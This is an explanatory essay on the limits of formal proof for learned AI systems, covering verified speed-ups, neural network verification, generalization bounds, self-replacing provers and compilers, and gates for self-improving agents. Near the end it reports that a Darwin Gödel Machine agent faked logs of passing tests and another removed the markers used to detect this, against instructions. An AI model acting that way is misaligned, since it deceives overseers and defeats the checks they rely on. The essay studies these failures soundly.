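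For many tasks, the quality that matters most is missing from the specification. In the airline test, the specification covered rules such as who may have a refund. SEVerA's agent followed those rules in every conversation but still failed to resolve 47.4% of the customers' requests. Banerjee and colleagues could score afterwards whether the agent had resolved a request, but they had no specification from which to prove in advance that it would.

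## Why does proof say so little about learned competence?

Resolving a customer's request takes *learned competence*, skill that a system acquired from data and that no one has written down as a specification. People prove theorems about systems with such skill, including large language models, but the most complete theorems concern changes that do not affect the skill.

### Drafting text with a smaller model

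A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Each token takes a full run of the model, which often spends more time moving parameters from memory than doing arithmetic. One run can therefore check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to produce one.

*Speculative decoding* takes advantage of this. In the version that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) present in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in parallel. Let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x, and q(x) the draft model's. The software goes through the proposed tokens in order:

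1. It accepts x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)).
2. If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft probability q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of accepting a proposal | 0.75 | 1 |
| Probability that the draft proposes it and the software accepts | 0.6 | 0.2 |
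| Probability that it comes in as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the software rejects a quarter of its A proposals, which is 20% of all proposals. It always replaces a rejected A with B, because p − q, the target model's probability minus the draft model's, is negative for A. The final probabilities of A and B match the target model's.

The general proof follows the same steps. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the software accepts it is

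q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Let β be the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, so the software rejects a proposal with probability 1 − β. The numbers max(0, p(x) − q(x)) equal p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), so they add up to 1 − β. A rejection followed by x therefore has probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the probability that x is proposed and accepted, min(p(x), q(x)), gives p(x). This holds at every position, so the whole text has the same distribution as text from the target model alone. Two runs may still produce different texts, as they may with the target model alone.

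The proof holds for any draft model, so the draft model is another proposer that can safely be unreliable. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter translation model 1.25 times as fast using only a lookup table based on the previous word as the draft model. A draft model with 77 million parameters made it 2.6 times as fast. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, a 2024 paper, proves that no exact method of this general kind can accept drafts more often than this one does.

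The speed-up still has to be measured. If every proposal has the same chance α of acceptance and each draft has k tokens, one run of the target model yields on average

(1 − α<sup>k+1</sup>) / (1 − α)

tokens, which is 3.69 when α is 0.8 and k is 5. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that acceptance falls at later positions in the draft, so the real yield is lower.

Software that serves language models also has to meet the theorem's conditions, which *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) sets out. For example, many programs adjust the probabilities to discourage repetition. This adjustment must depend only on accepted text, because counting rejected tokens would change the distribution. Other systems deliberately give up exactness. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), many use relaxed rules that can accept a token merely because it is among the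 target model's top choices.

### Larger networks and exact attention

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by parameters called *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Net2Net, a method from 2016, enlarges a network without changing what it computes.

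Suppose a unit has the value h, and the next layer multiplies it by 6. Net2Net adds a copy of the unit and changes both outgoing weights to 3. Since 3h + 3h = 6h, the next layer receives the same total. Net2Net can also insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that this works with ReLU, because applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, but not with sigmoid or tanh, two other common activation functions. For Transformers, the networks behind most language models, *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found that most existing methods preserved the function only approximately, and it presents an exact method.

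The enlarged network is no more skilled than the old one, and it takes more computation to run. Developers enlarge the network because they plan to train it further. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) explains that preserving the function avoids wasting computation on recovering the old performance. Any gain in skill comes from the later training, which the proof doesn't cover.

*Attention*, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens, can also be reorganized exactly. It calculates a weighted average of values v<sub>i</sub>, where a token with score s<sub>i</sub> has weight e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>:

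output = (sum of e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> × v<sub>i</sub>) / (sum of e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>)

The direct method stores a score for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Algorithms such as FlashAttention go through the tokens in blocks and keep running totals of the weighted values and the weights. Suppose the weights are 1, 3 and 4 and the values are 10, 2 and 5. The first two tokens give totals of 16 and 4. The third adds 20 and 4, so the output is 36 / 8 = 4.5, the same as when all three are averaged at once. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, though rounding can make their results differ slightly.

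Checking that real software performs the same calculation is harder. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that uses an e-graph to compare two implementations of the same language model. Emerge proves some of the rewrite rules it needs with an SMT solver, but relies on random tests for attention code that the solver cannot analyze. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new issues that developers confirmed, but its reports of equivalence may rest partly on tests rather than proof.

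The theorems about speculative decoding, Net2Net and exact attention hold for any weights, trained or random, as do SEVerA's contracts. If a model gives bad medical advice, speculative decoding makes it produce that advice faster, with the same probability as before.

### A theorem for fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model on further examples. Each step makes small changes to the parameters that should improve the model's answers on a few of those examples. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a step made the model better. The theorem might be

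average score of the new model on D > average score of the old model on D

where D is the distribution of tasks the model will face, and the score rates each answer.

If D is a fixed list of 1,000 questions with an answer key, the developer can prove this by running both models and counting correct answers. But the developer wants the model to do well on questions that aren't on the list, and there are four obstacles to proving that it will.

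A proof about a network's score needs a mathematical definition of that score, and nobody has one for a good summary or a picture of a cat. Developers train networks for such tasks because they can collect examples but cannot write down the rule. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes specifying what a network should do as a difficult problem that is "at most partially solved". A substitute such as user ratings is easy to calculate but may reward the wrong thing.

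Developers have no trusted axioms about the world from which to prove that a new model will perform better. A rain forecast is easy to score afterward, but proving that a new model will forecast better next year requires axioms about next year's weather. A proof about a chatbot would need axioms about what people will ask, because D depends on it. A faster subroutine avoided this problem because its outputs stayed the same, so the environment's responses canceled when the old and new versions were compared. They don't cancel for a fine-tuned model because its answers change.

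The proof about increasing subsequences worked because every entry in the table had a meaning that could be stated in a lemma. Nobody can state such a meaning for each of a language model's billions of parameters. Fine-tuning may also change a large share of them at once, so the developer can't confine the proof to a small edited part.

A learned improvement may hold only on average. Suppose the old model answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new model may have gained 50 correct answers and lost 30. It is better on this list, but it is not a refinement of the old one, because anyone who relied on one of those 30 answers is worse off. If users ask those 30 questions much more often than the other 50, the new model is worse on average too. An equivalence proof covers every input, so it holds regardless of how common each one is.

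### What network verifiers can prove

Researchers who verify neural networks work around the missing specification by proving narrower properties. The most common is *local robustness*, which means that a network classifies a particular image, such as a photo of a cat, the same way even if every pixel changes slightly. Researchers can state this property without defining what a cat looks like.

A verifier calculates bounds on the values that units can take. Suppose x is between −2 and 2, and the verifier has to prove that

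y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is never negative. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these bounds allow y to be anywhere from −1 to 2. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. If x is below 0, both terms are 0. If x is between 0 and 1, y equals x. If x is above 1, y equals 1. In every case, y is at least 0. A network with n such units may need up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, so good verifiers use tighter bounds and split as rarely as possible.

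The annual competition for these tools shows how far they have come. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
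|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The success rates depend heavily on which problems people submitted. For the vision transformers and both sets of mid-sized image classifiers, the proposers removed problems that a basic method could already solve. The problems for VGGNet16, the largest network, range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel.

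A robust network can still be wrong. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of test images correctly. The sentence classifiers failed most checks of whether a sentence keeps its classification across a region containing its reworded versions.

The proofs are also less certain than those Lean checks. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not solve. But the proposers had removed any problem for which a standard search could find a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose. The organizers also judged ten of ACT's answers to other problems incorrect, so its perfect score is weak evidence.

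The formal meaning of a network is also unsettled. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers often treat a network's values as exact real numbers, even though the network rounds them when it runs. ONNX, the standard file format for networks in this field, has no formal semantics. The paper's new language for stating properties has one, and it lets users specify the kind of numbers involved.

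### Using the old network as the specification

Teuber and colleagues verify a new network against an old one, much as Ye and colleagues verified Lean functions against existing ones. The new network might be a *pruned* version of the old one, with parts removed to make it smaller and faster. One definition of equivalence requires the outputs to differ by less than a fixed amount ε. Another requires both networks to choose the same class.

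The tool VeryDiff bounds the difference between two networks at every layer. Suppose one network multiplies x by 2 and the other by 2.01, where x is between 0 and 10. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.1, which would allow the outputs to differ by up to 20.1. Bounding the difference directly gives 0.01x, which is at most 0.1. On networks that recognize handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases of ε-equivalence, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN.

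These cases cover small regions around particular images. Pruning changes some answers, so it is usually impossible to prove that two networks choose the same class over a large range of inputs. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried requiring agreement only where the old network is confident. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. For three of these networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident.

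Some proofs can be partly reused after a network changes. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that much of a proof about the original network stayed valid after *quantization*, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. Pruning disrupted the proofs more.

None of this gives the developer a theorem about fine-tuning. A training step that improves a model's skill has to change some of its answers, so a proof that every answer stayed the same would show that the step hadn't improved the model's skill.

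### What stronger provers change

AI systems have become much better at proofs, as GPT-6 Astra's additions to CompCert show. They can also write verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, was built with Claude Code over two months. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

This progress mainly helps with the lack of structure in a network's parameters. A stronger prover may find tighter bounds or useful lemmas that people have missed. But Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some pairs of equivalent networks have no short proof of equivalence for any prover to find.

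Proof search also can't supply missing facts about the world. Even a prover that found every existing proof could not derive the questions a model will receive next month from arithmetic and the model's parameters. It could draft a formal definition of a good summary, but people would still have to judge whether the definition matched what they wanted. Once somebody has supplied a score and a distribution of questions, the prover can prove statements about the average score, as it can about any other mathematical quantity.

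### Skills with an exact checker

Theorem proving is a learned skill with an exact specification, because Lean can check every answer. Unless the checker has a bug, any proof it accepts is valid, whatever the weights of the model that wrote it. But this guarantee doesn't cover how often the model will succeed. If fine-tuning raises a model's success rate on a collection of theorems from 40% to 50%, the developer still has no proof that it will do better on the theorems people want proved next year.

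An exact checker makes it possible to avoid losses. A system can keep both models, try the new one first, and use the old one whenever the new one's proof fails the check. If the old model always gives the same answer to the same question, the combined system provably solves everything the old model solved. One newly solved problem is then enough to prove a strict improvement, though the system takes longer on some problems. This doesn't work for summaries, because there is no exact checker to determine when to fall back.

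In a game, the rules define the score and almost the entire environment, so only the opponent is unknown. One approach is to prove that a program never loses to any opponent. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can check every position the program might reach, but chess has far too many. Another approach is to fix the opponent. If both players are deterministic programs, running the match proves who wins. But a new version that beats the old one may lose to a third program that the old version beats.

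### Generalization bounds

A *generalization bound* is a theorem about how a trained model will perform on examples it has not seen. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove one for language models fine-tuned on problems whose answers a program can check. It assumes that the training problems are independent random draws from the same distribution as future ones. For any chosen δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

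true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and C is the number of bits needed to write down the change in the model's parameters. A model can look better on its training problems than it is. When C is small, there are few possible changes, so it is less likely that one of them did well by luck.

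If C is 5,000, m is 500,000, n is 64 and δ is 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 6.6 percentage points. If C were 14,796 times as large, the amount subtracted would be more than 800 points, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Zhu and colleagues compressed the changes from ordinary fine-tuning by that factor on average. They trained a model normally, then trained a second one to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the normally trained models' accuracy.

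Zhu and colleagues tested this on a model with four billion parameters in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's by 9% to 51%. This comes close to the theorem the developer wanted. An automatic checker supplies the score, although for programming it only runs unit tests. The theorem doesn't require an explanation of how the network works, and it guarantees only average accuracy. It replaces axioms about the world with the assumption that future problems resemble the training problems, and they say the bounds fail if that assumption is false.

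Bounds for general language modeling are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures the error of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 7.37 bits per token. Its best bound guarantees only that the error is at most 14.84 bits, barely better than the 15.62 bits for guessing tokens at random. Some bounds are also for a compressed version of the model people use, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a bound may not hold for the original.

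A developer with fresh test questions can get a similar guarantee more easily. Suppose the new model scores 2 percentage points higher than the old one, as in the earlier example. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, about 15,000 randomly drawn questions are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the new model is better on average on questions from that source. Sharper methods may need fewer. The compression term disappears because nobody used these questions to choose the model. If the developer tries many models on the same questions and keeps the best, its high score may be partly luck, as can happen when an optimizer keeps the fastest of many noisy timings.

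## What happens to a system that accepts only proved changes to itself?

Some theorem provers and compilers have already replaced or rebuilt parts of themselves, backed by a proof that the result was correct. The tasks these programs perform have exact specifications.

### A proof checker that replaces itself

Milawa is a theorem prover that Jared Davis built around a small proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that the original checker is about 800 lines of Lisp and accepts only proofs written out in the most basic rules of logic. Such proofs are very long. Even deriving "B or A" from "A or B" takes two steps. One rule supplies "not A, or A", and another combines this with "A or B" to give "B or A".

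A user can define a new checker that accepts this as a single step, and then tell Milawa to switch to it. Milawa makes the switch only if the user has proved a *fidelity claim*, and the current checker has accepted the proof:

if the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, then some proof of the same formula would satisfy the original checker

The argument for the new rule about "or" is that anyone could replace each use of it with the two basic steps. Once Milawa has the general proof, nobody has to write those steps out again.

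Milawa goes through ten such switches, from level 1 to level 11. Level 2 adds 26 short rules like the one above, later levels add case splitting and rewriting, and level 11 can apply a whole series of proof methods as one step. Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof at each level to show the effect. These are some of the results:

| Level | Time to build the proof | Size (millions of Lisp cells) | Time to check it |
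|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – | – |
| 2 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 8,289 | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| 4 | 38 minutes | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 13 minutes | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 8 seconds | 27 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |

The levels were necessary because a direct proof of the fidelity claim for level 11 would have been far too large for the original checker. The proofs for level 2 alone take up 1.7 GB.

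A weak checker can approve a much more powerful one because the fidelity claim requires only a proof that the new checker adds no theorems to the original's, not a proof that the original's theorems are true. The whole series of switches therefore only makes Milawa faster, and its final version proves nothing that the first could not have proved with enough time and memory.

The fidelity claim does not guarantee that a new checker is useful, since a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen made each level accept the proof steps of the levels below it, so a new checker still accepted every proof the old one did.

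The first checker has no predecessor to approve it. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, a 2019 paper, points out that a bug in a prover might let it "prove" that it has no bugs. Davis and Myreen therefore used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that the machine code of its Lisp system runs the kernel correctly. The full series of switches takes five days on that Lisp system, about eight times as long as on a fast unverified one.

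### A compiler that compiles itself

CakeML, the verified compiler that RealCake extends, has compiled itself inside HOL4. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, describe the first version, and Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, gives a simpler account of the method:

1. The developers define the compiler in HOL4 as a mathematical function, compile, and prove that its output behaves like its input.
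2. A tool turns this function into a CakeML program P, with a proof that P computes the function.
3. HOL4 works out compile(P) by logical inference. The result is a theorem, compile(P) = M, where M is a particular list of bytes.
4. By step 1, M behaves like P, and by step 2, P computes compile. M is therefore machine code for the compiler, with a proof that it is correct.

The theorem's one exception is that M may stop early if it runs out of memory, because the CakeML language puts no limit on the size of lists and numbers.

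Developers often compile a compiler with an earlier version of itself, but they must trust the earlier version. Here, the proof about M depends on HOL4 and on the semantics of the two languages, not on CakeML checking its own successor.

Self-compilation also does not produce a series of improvements. If M compiles P, the result is M again, just as the compiler generator in an earlier section reproduced itself. CakeML later got a much better optimizer, but only because people designed one and proved it correct.

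### When a system has to rely on its successor's proofs

A system that acts on its proofs may need to prove that its own reasoning leads to true conclusions, which neither Milawa nor CakeML has to do. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares consider a system that has a default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof, from a set of axioms T, that the alternative is at least as good.

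Suppose the system is evaluating a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot check the successor's decisions in advance because it cannot predict what situations the successor will face. It therefore needs a general argument, and the natural one is that the successor will act only on what T proves, and whatever T proves is true.

But T cannot prove the second half of that argument. One case of it is "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. More generally, Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves a statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that T proves anyway. This *Löbian obstacle* can prevent a system from approving even a harmless rewrite.

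Adding the missing assumption to T makes T inconsistent and also supports bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of a system whose only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. The system reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

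One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms than its predecessor, but a system that starts with seven levels of axioms can then rewrite itself only seven times. Another uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which can confirm the next one's conclusions, but only for some kinds of statement, such as "for every time t, the system has not caused a disaster up to t". Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

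They also found that a Gödel machine has trouble proving that any rewrite is a strict improvement. If its axioms are inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later prove anything, so it might adopt the best possible plan by luck. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its axioms are consistent.

A speed-up avoids much of this problem. If the new proof searcher provably makes the same decisions as the old one in the same order, any mistake the axioms cause will occur with both, so the mistakes cancel in the comparison, as the rewards did earlier. The machine still has to show that making those decisions sooner does no harm.

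### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

The Löbian obstacle affects systems that reason about their own proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on any automatic gate, whether it uses proofs, tests or a trained model. They give each program a score and define two requirements:

- A gate is *sound* if it accepts a new program only when that program scores higher than the current one.
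- A gate is *complete* if it accepts every new program that scores higher.

Their main example uses a very simple score. A program gets 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise gets 0. The current program, p, outputs 0, so it scores 0. Suppose some gate always gives an answer and is both sound and complete. Someone could then write a new program, q, that does the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
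2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If it rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. The gate errs in both cases, so no such gate can exist.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they add a specific program that defeats the gate, much as a proposer might learn to exploit a reviewer. They also rule out some ways around the problem. A gate that only needs to find one improvement in a list of proposals can fail in the same way. So can a gate that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time, because a computer could try all its random choices and take the majority answer. Keeping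 the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that asks a person.

### What a proof gate misses

A proof gate accepts a program only if it has a proof that the program scores higher than the current one. It is sound as long as its proof system is, but it rejects some programs that are improvements. Suppose the gate searches for a proof up to some length and then gives up. Let q be a program that runs the gate on itself and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, where only 1 scores higher than the current program. If the gate accepted q, q would output 0, and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound gate therefore rejects q, which then outputs 1 and is an improvement.

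Moser and colleagues show that every proof gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list all the provable improvements by going through all possible proofs, but it cannot list all the true ones. To show that q is better than p, it would have to establish that p never outputs 1, even if p runs forever, and no procedure can do this for every such p. Some true improvements are therefore unprovable. There must be infinitely many of them, because a finite number could simply be added to the list of provable improvements to complete it.

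This does not show how many useful improvements a proof gate would miss. The programs in the argument are unusual, and Moser and colleagues stress that their theorems describe the worst case. The four obstacles in the last section are a more serious limit in practice because they apply to ordinary changes such as fine-tuning.

The theorem covers scores that depend only on the function a program computes. Equivalent programs compute the same function, so they have the same score. By this measure, a gate that requires equivalence therefore accepts no improvements. The changes it accepts can improve only a program's running time or its use of other resources.

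### Higher test scores, worse programs

Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it uses a score it can compute. For example, the gate might run each of a limited number of candidates for at most T steps and count only the answers produced in that time. The program q is no longer a problem because it has to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps.

But this gate is only as good as its score. Suppose there are 2k tasks, and the first program solves all of them correctly but too slowly, so its test score is 0. Each new version solves one task faster and stops solving another. With k = 3, the versions compare as follows:

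| Version | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too late | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change because each one raises the test score. For any k, a series of k such changes raises the test score from 0 to k and halves the true score. This can happen without anyone designing the programs to deceive the gate. The losses are in answers that take longer than the test's time limit. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would expose these losses.

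A gate that required equivalence would reject all three changes, since each one loses a correct answer. It would accept a version that solved all six tasks in time, which would raise the test score from 0 to 6 and leave the true score at 6. A speed-up can therefore raise a score that has a deadline, but not one that depends only on the answers.

### Systems that test their own changes

Most systems that rewrite themselves today rely on tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Even a change that seems certain to help, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, could confuse the language model that has to use the tool.

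Their system starts with one coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The agent's language model never changes.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools and a step that generated several solutions and ranked them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The agents' changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues put other models inside the agent, which suggests the gains were not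 just luck on one test.

Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some of the best agent's ancestors were worse than their own parents. A rule that accepted only strict improvements would have rejected those changes, whether or not it also required proofs.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Their system estimates an agent's potential from the scores of all its descendants. It outperformed earlier methods on both benchmarks tested and used less computing time. One agent, developed with the small model GPT-5 mini and then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. The researchers also showed that, under certain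 assumptions, perfect knowledge of this potential would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices, though in practice the system can only estimate it from tests.

Tests can also reward cheating. Sakana AI reports that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a fake log showing that it had run and passed its tests. When the team asked the system to fix such behavior, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team used to detect the behavior, although the instructions forbade this.

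### Checking the answers instead of the changes

Theorem provers allow another option. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools and whole method of looking for proofs, but not the software that scores it. That software ignores the agent's own reports of success and has Lean recheck every proof. It also rejects unfinished proofs and any attempt to substitute a different theorem.

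The first version of the agent attempted each theorem once and solved 12.7% of 244 problems that the team had kept out of its development. After 15 generations, the best version solved 45.1%. During development, the system replaced problems that every agent could solve, often with harder ones. With a fixed set of problems, the best agent solved only 32.0%.

Lean's checks guarantee that the proofs are correct, but they don't guarantee the success rate, which did not rise steadily from one version to the next. The method also started from a deliberately simple agent. Li and colleagues note that Goedel-Architect, which uses a human-designed method, solves 99.2% of problems of the same kind.

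### Speeding up the training of AI models

AI developers also use AI to speed up their own software. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. By these figures, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve changed the rule for dividing large matrices into blocks, which affects the speed of the calculation but not its mathematical result.

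AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel about 32% faster by rewriting compiler-generated code. The team compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Their review is stronger than testing alone, but it is not a machine-checked proof.

A gate that requires proof of equivalence could in principle accept both kinds of change, provided its specification allowed for any differences in rounding. The benefit to Gemini is also indirect. Shorter training runs make it cheaper to train a model or try new ideas. Changes in what the model can do come from those ideas and the additional training.

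### How far speed-ups alone could take a system

Speed can matter a great deal when a system can recognize a correct answer. Suppose a theorem prover has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt, and it can make ten attempts an hour. Its chance of success within an hour is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40%

If every attempt takes half as long, the prover can make 20 attempts and its chance of success rises to 64%. At ten times the original speed, the chance rises to more than 99%. Anyone who tested the prover with a one-hour limit would conclude that it had become much better at mathematics.

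But each attempt is the same as before. The old prover would do just as well given ten hours instead of one, and no speedup helps with a problem it has no chance of solving. If it already solves a problem within the hour 99% of the time, a faster version can gain at most one percentage point. The benefit also depends on an exact checker, which tasks such as writing summaries lack.

Milawa is the best example of how much this kind of improvement can achieve. The original checker could not handle a proof that level 11 checked in under three minutes, although both accept the same theorems. Milawa's large gains came from replacing long sequences of steps with general rules. A large language model has less to gain from this, because most of its work is arithmetic that developers have already optimized heavily. Exact methods such as speculative decoding can still make it two or three times as fast.

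Faster search could also find the next speed-up sooner. This can continue only if the system keeps finding improvements of similar size, and the evidence so far is modest. The applications that Ye and colleagues optimized became 1.12 times as fast on average. Ten more rounds with the same gain would make them about 3.5 times as fast as at the start, but later rounds usually have less waste to remove.

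Supporters of a gate that accepts only proved speed-ups can point to its reliability. After a thousand such changes, the system still computes the same function as the first version, so what people learned about its answers still holds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fake test logs would not have gotten a change through this gate, which requires a proof. People would still have to watch for the effects of the system acting faster and for errors in the trusted base.

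The objection to an equivalence gate is that it rejects most changes developers want. The changes that raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score from 20.0% to 50.0% altered how the agent edited files and chose between solutions, so the gate would have blocked them. It would also block bug fixes, fine-tuning and the new proof methods that Li and colleagues' agent found. A developer who used only this gate would soon fall behind one who also accepted tested changes.

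A developer can set different requirements for different kinds of change. Equivalent rewrites could be accepted automatically once they have a proof and a measured speed-up, while changes in behavior would need fresh tests and a person's approval. Reviewers would then not have to check thousands of routine optimizations, but their decisions about the remaining changes would be no easier.
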